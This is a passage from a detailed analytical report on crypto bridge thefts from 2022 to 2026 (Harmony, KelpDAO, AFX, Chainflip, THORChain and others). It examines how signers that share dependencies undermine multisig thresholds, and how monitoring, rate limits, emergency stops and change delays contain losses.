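or about 2.3%. For the 2-of-4 rule that the contract actually had, the same calculation gives about 1.4%. These are high figures for holders who share nothing. A single key would carry a 5% risk, so the 2-of-5 rule only roughly halves it. If the risk per key were above about 13%, a 2-of-5 multisig would be easier to rob than a wallet with one key, because the thief would have so many pairs to choose from.

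Now suppose one company holds all the keys and has a 5% chance of a breach. In the worst case, an intruder who breaches the company gets every key. In a milder case, the keys are stored separately, and the intruder has a 50% chance of getting each one. The 50% is an assumption, since nobody knows how hard it was to reach Harmony's second key after the first.

| Rule | Independent holders | One company, even chance for each key | One company, all keys fall together |
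|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-4 | 1.4% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 5% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.94% | 5% |

With independent holders, going from 2-of-5 to 4-of-5 cuts the risk of theft by a factor of about 750. In the milder single-company case, it cuts the risk only by a factor of about four. If all the keys are stolen together, it makes no difference, and even a 5-of-5 rule would leave the risk at 5%. A company that keeps all the keys gains from a higher threshold only if the extra keys are harder to steal than the first two.

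Harmony's attacker may have had time to collect more than two keys. By the company's dates, the theft came six days after the developer was deceived. The company's update said that the decrypted keys included the ones that signed the withdrawals, so there may have been others. If the attacker could have decrypted four keys by the same method, a 4-of-5 rule would at most have delayed the theft.

The higher threshold also made a lockout more likely, since Harmony could now lose only one key and still release funds. If Harmony still held all five keys itself, the change increased the risk of lockout while adding an uncertain amount of protection against theft. An outsider who read only the contract would have seen an improvement, because four of five is well above the two-thirds that Ahmadvand and colleagues require for their top grade on thresholds, but would not have seen that the added protection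 was uncertain.

### Attribution and recovery

Harmony offered the attacker $1 million and said it would advocate against criminal charges if the funds were returned. The attacker didn't reply and began sending the ether through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' deposits to hide where withdrawals come from. CryptoPotato reported that the attacker was sending 100 ether about every six minutes.

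Elliptic linked the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group within days. The FBI confirmed the link on 23 January 2023, attributing the theft to Lazarus and APT38, the same two names it had given for Ronin. Claims Journal's *FBI Says N. Korea-Related Hacker Group Behind Crypto Firm Heist* (2023) reports the bureau's view that such thefts help pay for North Korea's ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

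Earlier that month the hackers had moved more than $60 million of the stolen ether through Railgun, another privacy service, and converted part of it to bitcoin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Confirms Lazarus Group Was Behind $100m Harmony Hack*, exchanges froze some of this money, and the remaining bitcoin went to 11 addresses the FBI identified. Candid.Technology reports that 124 bitcoin were blocked at the exchange Huobi.

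Harmony's users were in a weaker position than Ronin's, whom Sky Mavis had promised to repay in full. Harmony first proposed a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that takes effect only if its users adopt new software. The fork would have created new units of the chain's currency, ONE, over three years. According to ForkLog (2022), Harmony would have issued 2.4 billion ONE to cover half the losses or 4.97 billion to cover all of them. Either option would have diluted the holdings of everyone who owned ONE, including people who had never used the bridge, and users overwhelmingly opposed the plan.

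The Block's *Harmony announces update on Horizon Bridge attack recovery plan* reports that in September 2022 Harmony replaced its earlier plan with a proposal to draw on its foundation's treasury and create no new tokens. How much users eventually received is unclear. Bridge Incident Registry's *Harmony Horizon Bridge 2022 exploit* lists the recovery as partial, reimbursement as still in progress and the bridge as never reopened, but the entry is unsigned and describes its own recovery details as incomplete.

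## Checking for dependencies the signers share: thefts from 2023 to 2026

At Ronin and Harmony, a thief who got inside one company could reach enough keys to take the money. Thieves have since done the same at several other bridges. In some later thefts, the signers may have been separate organisations, but they relied on the same data feed, display or program, and the thief attacked that.

### A catalogue of 72 bridge hacks

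In November 2026, Ahmadvand and colleagues published a catalogue of 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. They had AI agents collect reports from existing databases and security firms, then checked every entry themselves.

They sort the hacks by whether the bridge's code worked as intended. If a bug let the attacker do something the code should have blocked, the hack counts as a code bug, as at Wormhole. If the code worked but the attacker exploited how people had set up the bridge, it counts as a set-up failure, as at Ronin. The table's figures since 2023 are sums of the catalogue's individual entries.

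| Cause | Hacks, 2021–2026 | Losses | Hacks since 2023 | Losses since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 43 | $1,933 million | 25 | about $120 million |
| Set-up failure | 29 | $1,589 million | 20 | about $855 million |

Since 2023, set-up failures have made up fewer than half of the hacks but 88% of the losses. Five thefts (KelpDAO, Mixin, Multichain, HECO and Orbit Bridge) account for about 92% of the $855 million lost to set-up failures. Without KelpDAO, set-up failures' share of all losses falls to 82%.

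The largest losses came from cases where attackers captured a threshold, or enough signers' keys to approve a withdrawal. These 11 cases cost $1,095 million. Ronin and Harmony account for $640 million of that, even though the catalogue values the Ronin theft at $540 million, well below the usual estimate of about $620 million. The eight cases since 2023 cost about $454 million.

All three authors work for the Monad Foundation, which supports the Monad blockchain, and they built their assessment tools for bridges that serve it. They also acknowledge that sorting the hacks took judgement. They list the May 2026 theft from THORChain as an "admin-key compromise" but count it as a code bug in their totals. Moving it to the other group would raise the 88% by about one percentage point, so the main finding doesn't depend on that choice.

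Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue as Verus exploit brings 2026 total* (2026) cites the security firm PeckShield's total of almost $329 million for bridge hacks in 2026 up to mid-May. The catalogue's entries for the same months add up to a similar amount, about $336 million. The KelpDAO theft makes up most of both totals, so their agreement is little evidence that the smaller cases were counted correctly.

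A more serious limit is that the catalogue includes only hacked bridges. It can show that many of them had shared control before the theft, but not how many bridges with shared control have stayed safe.

Ahmadvand and colleagues judge whether signers are independent by asking whether the signers share an organisation, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other chain. They grade a bridge by the worst of the four answers, because signers who share only one of these can still fail together.

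### One operator

Multichain lost $126 million in July 2023. It used the threshold signatures described earlier, with each signing node holding a share of a key, so in principle no node could sign alone. But according to Ahmadvand and colleagues, all the nodes were in one personal cloud account. Whoever controlled that account could move the money alone, or shut down the nodes and lock everyone out. The use of threshold signatures also meant that outsiders had even less information than at Ronin, where they could see nine public keys.

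The catalogue has several similar cases. At Poly Network, also in July 2023, thieves copied the signers' keys from one build environment, the system that turns source code into running programs. Force Bridge, robbed in June 2025, required signatures from three of its four validators, but one company, Magickbase, ran all four. The evidence is weaker for two larger thefts. Mixin, which lost $200 million in September 2023, reportedly kept its signing material in one cloud database, but the exact arrangement is uncertain. Orbit Bridge paid out $82 million on valid signatures, but its operator disputes that anyone stole the validators' keys.

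The AFX theft is better documented. AFX Trade is an exchange on Arbitrum, a blockchain that records its results on Ethereum. According to Halborn's *Explained*, AFX's bridge divided 10,000 votes among seven validators and required two-thirds of them for a withdrawal. On 22 July 2026 someone used five of the seven keys to withdraw 24.15 million USDC. Rekt's anonymous article *AFX Trade* puts the five validators' combined vote at 7,142, above the threshold of 6,667.

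Halborn calls the division of votes unequal, but 7,142 is almost exactly five-sevenths of 10,000, so the shares may have differed only by rounding. In that case, four validators would have had about 5,714 votes, 953 fewer than required, and the thief would have needed five keys.

AFX ran all seven validators itself, and Ahmadvand and colleagues report that an internal control system had privileged access to all of them. That system used Ansible, a common tool for configuring many servers at once. According to a statement AFX made three days after the theft, summarised in ThreatCluster's *AFX Trade Suffers Major Social Engineering and Infrastructure Attack* (2026), the attackers deceived people to get into the development environment, then moved on to the systems that build AFX's software and to the validators.

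AFX had announced an audit by the security firm Zellic 49 days earlier. Rekt, citing AFX's documentation, notes that the audit covered the bridge contract and not the whole platform. Zellic could confirm that the contract counted votes correctly, and the contract did so during the theft. Judged on its threshold alone, the bridge would also have qualified for Ahmadvand and colleagues' top grade, which requires a threshold of at least two-thirds.

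Investigators at zeroShadow and SEAL, two groups that trace stolen cryptocurrency, thought North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers were very likely responsible. Rekt treats that attribution as preliminary.

### One cloud account

Shibarium, a blockchain with its own bridge to Ethereum, lost $2.4 million in September 2025. It had twelve validators, and Ahmadvand and colleagues report that ten of their keys were in a single account at Amazon's key management service.

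Such a service, like the one Harmony used, carries out requests from any software with the right credentials, so anyone who controlled the account could obtain ten signatures. Separate accounts would have helped only if different people had administered them.

The arrangement was also vulnerable to lockout. If Amazon had closed the account or its owner had lost access to it, only two working keys would have remained.

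Shibarium had a further weakness that a list of keyholders would not have shown. Its validators' votes depended on stake, the tokens they had pledged, and an attacker could borrow stake through a flash loan, which is repaid within the same transaction. Anyone checking a scheme that weights votes by stake has to find out how quickly someone could acquire votes, as well as who has them today.

### One data feed

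Deceiving the signers can be as effective as stealing their keys. KelpDAO, a project that issues the rsETH token in return for ether deposits, lost about $292 million this way on 18 April 2026. Its bridge ran on LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains, and accepted any message that a single verifier had approved.

That verifier got its data about the other chain from RPC nodes, which are servers that supply information from a blockchain. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 6 March, when an attacker deceived one of the company's developers. From there the attacker reached the company's cloud systems and tampered with its RPC nodes. The verifier then approved a message about an event that had never happened. The bridge's Ethereum contract paid out 116,500 rsETH, or 99.8% of the 116,723.52 that Ahmadvand and colleagues say it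 had held shortly before.

Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO audit passed, $292M left anyway* says the contract worked exactly as designed. It describes the money as sitting "behind a single key". This describes the threshold fairly but may mislead someone looking for a remedy, because a hardware device that protected the verifier's key perfectly would still have signed the false message.

The two companies dispute who was responsible for the setting. According to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*, LayerZero said Kelp had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one, and Kelp replied that LayerZero had approved the change. LayerZero has since made three verifiers the default and requires all three to agree. Kelp moved its bridge to Chainlink.

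Keeping the second verifier would have stopped the theft only if it got its information from other servers. Two verifiers that query the same RPC nodes will receive the same false data and both sign it. The new three-of-three default has the same limitation, and it also stops all messages if one verifier fails.

A verifier's name also doesn't indicate how many machines run it. LayerZero calls its verifiers "decentralized verifier networks", but Schmitt writes in *Containing our LayerZero DVN in response to the KelpDAO incident* that his company, Brale, found its own verifier running on a single node and shut it down the night of the theft.

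Ahmadvand and colleagues' top grade for data feeds requires at least three RPC providers. A signer must compare the providers' answers, not just check that the providers are online, and refuse to sign if the answers differ. At Alephium's bridge in May 2026, by contrast, the software continued after a check failed and accepted invented events.

Using separate providers doesn't protect signers who all misread a genuine event in the same way. THORChain, a network for exchanging coins between blockchains, had two thefts of this kind in 2021. In June, its software identified coins by their symbols, so it credited a fake token called ETH as real ether. In July, it mistook refunds for deposits. The events had really taken place on the other chain, so every honest node following the same rule would have approved them, however high the signing threshold was.

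### One display

The thefts in the catalogue are all from bridges, but the most expensive failure of a shared dependency was at an exchange. In February 2025, Bybit lost $1.4 billion from a multisig wallet, more than the combined losses from all 20 set-up failures in the catalogue since 2023. The signers each approved with their own keys, but the software they shared displayed a routine transfer while they signed a transaction that gave the attacker control of the wallet.

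A signature proves that a key signed a particular message, but not that the person holding the key knew what the message said. In the toy scheme from earlier, a screen could show the message 5 while the signing device receives 2. The device would return 29, a valid signature on 2, and the signer would believe they had approved 5.

If all the signers use the same wallet software, a thief who alters that software can deceive them all. Adding signers who use the same software doesn't prevent this, and neither does storing their keys more safely. If a transaction needs m signatures and fewer than m signers rely on any one display, at least one of the people who sign will see the transaction through something else. That person has to decode the transaction and compare it with what the others see, which is inconvenient and easy to skip when hundreds of earlier transactions were genuine.

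Protos places Bybit and Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, among a group of thefts that combined deception of staff with attacks on software suppliers. Drift lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, after an attacker took over the administrative powers of its Security Council. Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's explanation that the attack involved "durable nonces". This Solana feature keeps a signed transaction valid until someone submits it, possibly long afterwards. A signer who uses it therefore has to consider what the transaction could do later as well as today. Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people, though Drift's first statement did not establish how the takeover happened.

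### One program on every machine

Common control explains the AFX theft well because AFX ran every validator, but it does not explain the theft from Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains. Chainflip divided its signing key among 150 validators and required 100 of them to sign. It also replaced the key every three days, so a thief collecting shares slowly would have to start again.

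On 21 November 2026 an attacker emptied Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) first reported the Ethereum loss. The next day, The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) reported the bitcoin theft. Chainflip's own report, published on 23 November, raised the total to about $12.6 million.

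Coinzeitung's *Chainflip-Hack traf auch Bitcoin-Tresor* summarises that report. The attacker never joined the group that signs, but registering a validator account with the minimum stake was enough to connect to the active validators. Chainflip suspects that a flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on the validators' machines and read the key shares, though it had not yet confirmed every step.

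If that account is right, the 100-of-150 rule offered little protection because the same flaw worked on one machine after another. Replacing the key every three days didn't help either, because the last change came less than two and a half days before the theft, and an automated attack can collect 100 shares in far less time than that.

The theft from THORChain on 15 May 2026 also began with its software, but the attacker did not have to break into the other signers' machines. THORChain keeps coins in vaults, and a committee of nodes holds shares of each vault's key. THORChain's third report on the incident gives the example of a committee of 18 nodes, 12 of which must sign. *One Bad Node* (Peterson, 2026) attributes the theft to a single node in a network of more than 100 and puts the loss at about $10.7 million across at least nine blockchains.

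The nodes used a signing protocol called GG20, in which they exchange encrypted information over several rounds. According to THORChain's first report, no single place ever holds the full key during this process. Ahmadvand and colleagues report that a node that had rotated into the committee nevertheless rebuilt the key by exploiting a flaw in the software. THORChain's second report describes a combination of three individually low-severity flaws that had been in the code since the network first used GG20. The attack did not affect other vaults or blockchains that use a different signature scheme, such as Solana.

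THORChain had already planned to replace GG20 with a newer protocol, DKLS. The available versions of DKLS could not identify which participant had caused a signing round to fail, so in November 2025 THORChain hired a company, Silence Labs, to build one that could. This lets the other holders exclude anyone who spoils a joint signature with a bad share. THORChain was still using GG20 at the time of the theft six months later.

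A flaw in shared signing software can cause a lockout as well as a theft. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes a flaw in several programs that participants use to jointly generate a key. The company's auditors first noticed it while reviewing Chainflip's code in 2023. One dishonest participant could secretly raise the number of shares needed to use the key, which could make later signatures invalid.

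Shamir's method shows how this is possible. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the participants build the key from straight lines, and two points are enough to recover a line. If one participant contributes a parabola, the sum of the contributions is also a parabola, and two points no longer determine it. If someone contributes a curve that takes four points to determine, even all three holders cannot recover the key. They need to detect this before they put anything valuable under the key's control.

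### Counting dependencies alongside parties

For each theft, the next table sets the stated rule beside what the signers shared.

| Theft | Stated rule | What the signers shared | What a thief had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multichain, 2023 | Threshold signature, m and n unclear | Operator and cloud account | One account |
| Bybit, 2025 | Multisig | Transaction display | One supplier's software |
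| Shibarium, 2025 | Twelve validators, votes weighted by stake | Cloud account for ten keys | One account, possibly with borrowed stake |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | 1 of 1 verifier | RPC nodes | One company's servers |
| THORChain, 2026 | About two-thirds, such as 12 of 18 | Signing protocol | One committee node |
| AFX, 2026 | 6,667 of 10,000 votes, seven validators | Operator's control system | One internal system |
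| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | Networking library (suspected) | One flaw, used on many machines |

The method used for Ronin can cover all of these if a checker lists dependencies as well as organisations. The checker records how many keys rely on each cloud account, data feed, display and program. A single dependency is enough for theft if an attacker who controls it can obtain m signatures, and enough for lockout if its failure can disable n − m + 1 keys. A flaw like THORChain's is worse because it lets one participant bypass the threshold.

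Under Chainflip's 100-of-150 rule, a thief needs 100 key shares, and the loss of 51 causes a lockout. If half of the validators had used one networking library and half another, a flaw in either would have exposed at most 75 key shares, too few for a theft. But a crash in either library would have left only 75 validators working, and the network would have stopped. With three libraries, each used by 50 validators, the network could have survived the failure of any one, and a thief would have needed flaws in two.

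Under a 5-of-9 rule, no more than four keys should share any one dependency, so the signers need at least three of each kind, such as three cloud providers and three data feeds. This is expensive, and each extra program also has to be maintained and checked. Chainlink's original bridge design applies the same idea in a limited way, with separate code bases for processing transfers and for monitoring them.

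A short calculation shows why adding signers can't make up for a shared dependency. Let P be the chance of theft if all the keys are independent, and let c be the chance that a shared flaw exposes enough of them. The chance of theft is then

c + (1 − c)P.

For the nine independent keys in the Ronin example, P was 0.0033%. If c is 0.1%, the total is about 0.103%, or about 31 times P. With 100 of 150 keys, P falls below one in 10⁹⁰, but the total is still 0.1%. The 0.1% is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often such flaws occur. Whatever the true value of c is, raising the threshold cannot bring the total below it.

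### What a blockchain can show about independence

Like Harmony's two-of-four rule, KelpDAO's setting was public, so outsiders could have seen before the theft that one approval was enough to release its deposits.

It is much harder to find out whether the signers are independent. Ahmadvand and colleagues consider 21 of 29 set-up failures visible in advance, but they count Ronin among the 21, so the figure already looked too high. Their appendix labels the evidence for each failure. Eleven of the 21 rest at least partly on chain observations, and the other ten, including Ronin, Multichain and Shibarium, rest on documents such as post-mortems.

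In those 11 cases, chain data mostly exposed a single key with too much power or a threshold that was too low. Force Bridge was the only one where the problem was one operator running several signers. Its 3-of-4 rule was visible on the chain, but the information that Magickbase ran all four validators came from elsewhere. AFX is among the eight cases that Ahmadvand and colleagues say outsiders could not have detected from chain data.

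Chain data can also make control look more concentrated than it is. When Ahmadvand and colleagues showed their assessments to the teams behind 37 tokens, the most common objection was that an account that appeared to have one key was actually controlled by several people through an off-chain multisig or threshold scheme. The ledger data could not confirm or rule this out, and the researchers kept those warnings but marked them as cautionary.

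After a theft, the ledger can help show what happened. Each Chainflip withdrawal on Ethereum has a number, normally one higher than the last. The thief's withdrawal had a 39-digit number, although the count had reached only about 315,000. Bitquery, a data firm cited by The Block, found that this was the only one of 299,677 signatures since 2023 to break the sequence. The signature was valid, but it had apparently not come through Chainflip's normal process.

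Such clues are easy to misread. Several hours after the first withdrawals, about 10.5 bitcoin left an older Chainflip vault, probably in a second theft. Chainflip later raised its count of stolen bitcoin from 122.86 to 133.34, a difference of about 10.48. Before that, The Block had suggested that Chainflip was moving its remaining money to safety, because the company had not listed the coins as stolen. Bitquery had noticed that Chainflip's key changed about an hour and 45 minutes after the Ethereum theft. But a new key does not protect coins still held under an old one, because whoever has the old shares can still move them.

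A checker needs evidence from the operators to establish that the signers are independent. Belenkov and colleagues note that some bridge projects run all their validators themselves while others let outside parties do it, so the checker first needs a list of who runs each one. The checker then needs to see which accounts can administer the machines, where each signer gets its data, and what software it uses to read and sign transactions. Ahmadvand and colleagues accept operators' statements on these points when the answer can't be found on the chain, but give a low grade if the signers' identities remain unknown. An operator's statement is weaker evidence than an inspection, especially when the operator has a reason to make its signers look independent.

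## Detecting a theft and limiting the loss

A careful check of the signers can still miss a dependency, so the scheme's designer also has to plan for a successful theft. The loss then depends on how fast money can leave and how soon someone stops it.

### Ronin's six days

The two withdrawals that emptied Ronin's bridge on 23 March 2022 were on Ethereum's public ledger from the start, but Sky Mavis did not notice them until 29 March, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin admitted in its post-mortem that the company "didn't have a proper tracking system for monitoring large outflows". The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* also treats the late discovery as a sign of weak monitoring.

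Failed withdrawals are a poor way to detect a theft because they happen only when the bridge has too little left to pay someone. If the thieves had taken half the money, users might have kept withdrawing for weeks before the bridge ran short.

A simple alert on large payments would have caught this theft, but it would also have gone off for the honest user's payment of 5,000 ether, worth about $17 million. To tell the two payments apart, someone has to check whether a matching burn took place on the other chain.

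Even an instant alert would not have saved the deposits, because both payments would already have gone through. When Sky Mavis found the theft, most of the money was still in the thieves' wallet, but the company had no way to take it back.

### Comparing the two chains

An accounting check compares what left the bridge on one chain with what came in on the other. A forged withdrawal has no matching burn or deposit, however the thief obtained the signatures.

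Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Count of Monte Crypto*, built a program called CrossChecked on this rule. It checks each withdrawal in three steps:

1. It finds the deposit or burn that the withdrawal refers to, usually by a number that the bridge copies from one chain to the other.
2. It checks that no earlier withdrawal has used the same deposit.
3. It compares the two amounts after fees. If it cannot work out the fee, it checks only that no more came out than went in.

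In the KelpDAO theft, the security firm BlockSec found that the Ethereum side had accepted message 308, although the other chain had sent messages only up to 307. Other thefts look normal until someone compares the chains. *BridgeShield* (2025) describes one at the QAN Platform's bridge, where the transactions on both sides had the expected format, status and log entries.

Like a second verifier, the monitor needs its own source of data. According to BlockSec, KelpDAO's attacker tampered with some of the verifier's RPC nodes and flooded the others with traffic, so the verifier fell back on the compromised ones.

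Liu and colleagues ran CrossChecked on more than 10 million past transfers at 11 bridges, which had suffered 12 large thefts between 2021 and 2023. It flagged all 2,305 transfers in those thefts and 568 others, together about 0.03% of the total. At Ronin, it flagged only the two forged withdrawals among 3 million transfers.

The test covered only thefts that went through a bridge's normal withdrawal function. Liu and colleagues left out the 2023 Multichain theft, for example, because the money went straight from a vault to the thief. A monitor that checks only bridge withdrawals could miss such a theft.

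### What the false alarms mean

At Harmony, CrossChecked examined over 336,000 transfers and raised 58 alerts. All 15 transfers in the theft were among them, so about one alert in four pointed to the theft. The other 43 break down as follows:

| Alerts | What CrossChecked found |
|---|---|
| 32 | Data that Liu and colleagues could not decode, so they could not confirm a deposit |
| 8 | Second payments on a deposit that the bridge had already paid out |
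| 2 | Payments smaller than the deposit |
| 1 | New tokens with no deposit behind them |

The double payments were real errors, not false alarms, although they yielded a profit of only a few hundred dollars. Liu and colleagues think someone was using a privileged key by hand to submit transactions that should not have gone through, and they conclude that Harmony had trouble running the bridge securely. An operator who investigated the alerts would have had good reason to review who could use that key.

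A false alarm is more disruptive if it halts the bridge than if it sends an email. Someone can look into 43 emailed alerts over a bridge's lifetime without much trouble, but each halt makes every user wait because of an odd transfer that may have involved very little money.

Liu and colleagues also monitored part of the Wormhole bridge live between October 2024 and June 2025. The system raised 103 alerts across 202,000 transfers, about one every two or three days. All were false alarms caused by bugs in its own code or in the RPC services it used, and many cleared up when it retried a few minutes later. No theft took place during the trial, but the system caught three simulated ones. Staff who receive a hundred false alarms may stop taking them seriously, so a monitor should at least retry before it alerts anyone.

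An early alert can still be valuable. *Xscope* (2022) reports a suspicious transaction at the Qubit bridge 43 days before thieves took $80 million, and suggests that noticing the transaction might have prevented the theft. But CrossChecked also flagged 114 Qubit transfers that were probably harmless tests, so staff could easily have dismissed a warning as another test.

A bridge can also hold back a suspicious payment without halting the others. In a design that Liu and colleagues tried on Wormhole's code, the contract pays only after a separate program, called a reporter, confirms the deposit. The design required changing fewer than 40 lines of code and added about $1 to the cost of a withdrawal on Ethereum. In a small test on trial networks, with the usual signature checks switched off, the contract paid 97 honest withdrawals and refused three forged ones. A related system called Bascule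 already guards more than $1 billion in bitcoin deposits for the company Lombard.

The reporter acts like an extra signer whose approval every payment needs. To steal funds, a thief must both obtain m validator keys and deceive or breach the reporter, but no payments can go through if the reporter fails.

### How a limit caps the loss

An emergency stop protects only what is still in the bridge. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that KelpDAO froze its core contracts about 46 minutes after the theft. The freeze blocked two further attempts, one of them for 40,000 rsETH (about $95 million) according to BlockSec, but the $292 million had already left in a single payment.

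A rate limit gives defenders time to use the stop. Suppose every payment out of the bridge draws on one allowance, which starts at C₀ and refills at a rate r. A thief who can forge any withdrawal takes C₀ immediately. If the defenders stop the bridge after a time Δ, the allowance has refilled by at most rΔ in the meantime, so the thief gets no more than C₀ + rΔ. The thief also cannot take more than V, the funds at risk. Ahmadvand and colleagues put the two together:

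loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}.

If a bridge has a withdrawal allowance of $1 million that refills by $1 million a day, a thief who is stopped after one hour can take at most about $1.04 million (the full allowance plus 1/24 of a day's refill). If nobody notices for six days, as at Ronin, the thief can take at most $7 million, about 1% of what Ronin lost. The table compares this limit with one 50 times larger.

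| Time until the stop | $1 million, refilling by $1 million a day | $50 million, refilling by $50 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | $1.03 million | $51.4 million |
| 1 hour | $1.04 million | $52.1 million |
| 14 hours | $1.58 million | $79.2 million |
| 6 days | $7 million | $350 million |

Cutting the response time from six days to one hour saves about $6 million under the smaller limit and almost $300 million under the larger one. A bridge with a larger limit therefore depends much more on good monitoring.

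Ronin set a daily limit of $50 million when it reopened in June 2022, but its rules were looser than the formula assumes. According to Ronin, the limit reset at midnight UTC, so a thief could have taken $50 million just before midnight and another $50 million just after. An administrator could also reset the limit early, so a thief with that administrator's access could have reset it repeatedly and taken up to V.

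Withdrawals of $10 million or more did not count towards the daily limit. They needed signatures from 90% of the validators, approval by a person and a seven-day review. The 2022 theft was noticed in less than a week, but a seven-day delay would have helped only if the reviewers checked for a matching burn. The money would still have been in the bridge during the review, so no user's withdrawal would have failed and alerted them.

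In August 2024, a faulty upgrade reduced the Ronin bridge's required vote to zero, but its withdrawal limits still worked. The Block reports that bots took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, the most that the bridge allowed for each in one transaction. The Ronin team paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal and credited the limit with preventing further damage. But a thief can exceed a per-transaction limit by sending another transaction. The bots' operators also returned the money, so the incident is weak evidence of what a determined thief could have taken in 40 minutes.

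Separate caps for separate currencies also add up, as they did here. The formula holds only if every withdrawal route draws on the same allowance. It also assumes that value leaves in instalments, which is true of coins but may not be true of a copied file of model weights.

### A simulation of past hacks

In their November 2026 paper, Ahmadvand and colleagues also modelled how limits and other controls would have affected 65 past bridge hacks with total losses of $3.52 billion. They entered a description of each bridge and attack into a program that calculated how much the attacker could take with each control on or off. They assumed the $1 million allowance from the example above and a stop after one hour.

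| Controls in the model | Total loss |
|---|---|
| None | $3.52 billion |
| Rate limit and emergency stop | $123 million |
| Rate limit, stop and a 48-hour delay on changes to keys or code | $120 million |
| The same three, plus preventive controls against set-up failures | $33 million |

The paper uses "containment" both for the limit and stop alone and for those two plus the delay, so $123 million and $120 million can look like conflicting results for the same controls. The last row corresponds to the 105-fold reduction in the paper's abstract. The preventive controls, such as independent signers, completely stopped 28 of the 29 set-up failures. Almost all the remaining $33 million came from 36 code bugs, where the limit and stop only capped the loss.

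The middle rows are higher than the cap alone would suggest. If each of the 65 hacks had cost at most $1.04 million, the total would have been at most about $68 million, so at least $52 million must have left by routes that the limit did not cover. The model does not limit payments made outside a bridge's contracts, which probably explains the difference.

These model results depend on a very strict limit. Under it, the Ronin user would have needed 16 days to withdraw 5,000 ether, even if nobody else was withdrawing. For a bridge as large as Ronin's in 2024, Ahmadvand and colleagues' top grade would allow withdrawals of about $42 million a day, or 5% of deposits. When they assumed that defenders took a day to stop the bridge, the reduction in losses fell from 105-fold to 59-fold. When they also assumed a $5 million limit, it fell to 18-fold, leaving losses of nearly $200 million.

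Ahmadvand and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed their grading scheme from the same hacks they tested it on. Stopping 28 of 29 hacks therefore shows that the preventive controls fit past failures, but it is much weaker evidence about future ones. The cap on losses is more reliable because it does not depend on how the thief got in, as long as the cap covers every way out and the thief cannot lift it.

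### Delays on changes to keys and code

A thief who can replace a bridge's program can remove its limit, so changes to the program need their own delay. In the model, where the limit always holds, the 48-hour delay saves only $3 million. On a real bridge, the delay may be what keeps the limit in place.

Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven hacks that depended on such a change and for which they could estimate how soon the theft followed.

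| Hack | What changed | Time from change to theft | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIMO, 2025 | Program | 24 seconds | $40,000 |
| Stake DAO, 2026 | Trusted contract on another chain | About 25 seconds after the last change | $91,000 |
| 402bridge, 2025 | Owner | Minutes | $18,000 |
| XLink, 2024 | Program | Under an hour | $4.3 million |
| ioTube, 2026 | Control of the bridge | 13 minutes or more | $4.4 million |
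| Yala, 2025 | Trusted contract on another chain | 32 days | $7.6 million |
| EvoDeFi, 2022 | Permission to remove deposits | About 165 days | $66 million |

In four of the seven hacks, the theft came within an hour. KelpDAO's team took 46 minutes to pause its contracts, so a similar response at DIMO would have come far too late. If a change has to wait 48 hours, the alert goes out two days before the thief can use the change, and someone can cancel it. In the model, a delay combined with a stop blocked the change in six hacks.

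However, the four fast thefts account for only about 5% of the money in the table. Almost 90% was stolen at Yala and EvoDeFi, where the change had been on the ledger for weeks or months before the theft. An alert could have been enough there, even without a delay, if it had reached someone willing to act. At EvoDeFi that person would have had to be outside the company, because Ahmadvand and colleagues classify the theft as an inside job.

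A delay helps only if someone uses the time to inspect the change. With two more days before Ronin's faulty 2024 upgrade, someone might have rehearsed it and found the zero threshold.

Delays also hold up urgent repairs, so a bridge with a 48-hour delay needs a way to halt immediately. Otherwise, thieves could exploit a known flaw while the repair waits. If any administrator can skip the delay, Ahmadvand and colleagues treat the bridge as having no delay, since a thief would target that administrator.

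### Who can stop everything

Anyone who can stop all payments can also lock out every rightful owner. Sky Mavis closed Ronin's bridge for 91 days after the 2022 theft. It first expected to reopen the bridge by the end of April, then in mid-to-late May, then in mid-June. It reopened the bridge on 28 June. Audits and repairs were good reasons to wait, but users had no fixed date after which they could withdraw their money.

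From 2 April, Binance let users withdraw ether through its own service instead, and they moved 46,000 ether that way. Ronin says the ether came from Axie Infinity's funds and the founding team. The bridge itself did not guarantee a way to withdraw, so users depended on Binance agreeing to help and on someone having enough money to cover the withdrawals.

A halt can trap money even without an attack. Shibarium's chain stalled under heavy use at its launch in August 2023. Withdrawals depended on the stalled part, so users' deposits were stuck until the chain recovered. An emergency stop can have the same effect if it also disables the only way to withdraw funds.

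The first rule to settle is who can stop the bridge. For their top grade, Ahmadvand and colleagues require that a stop need approval from at least two signers, but not from all of them. That way, one person cannot freeze the bridge alone, and one lost key cannot make a stop impossible. They also advise operators to keep the keys that stop the bridge separate from the keys that move money. If the same people hold both, a thief who obtains the signing keys may also be able to lift the stop.

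An automatic stop can also earn the top grade, and it reacts faster than any group of people. But if the alerts in the Wormhole trial had triggered such a stop, it could have closed the bridge up to 103 times, though no theft took place. Holding only the suspicious payment, as the reporter does, avoids most of that disruption.

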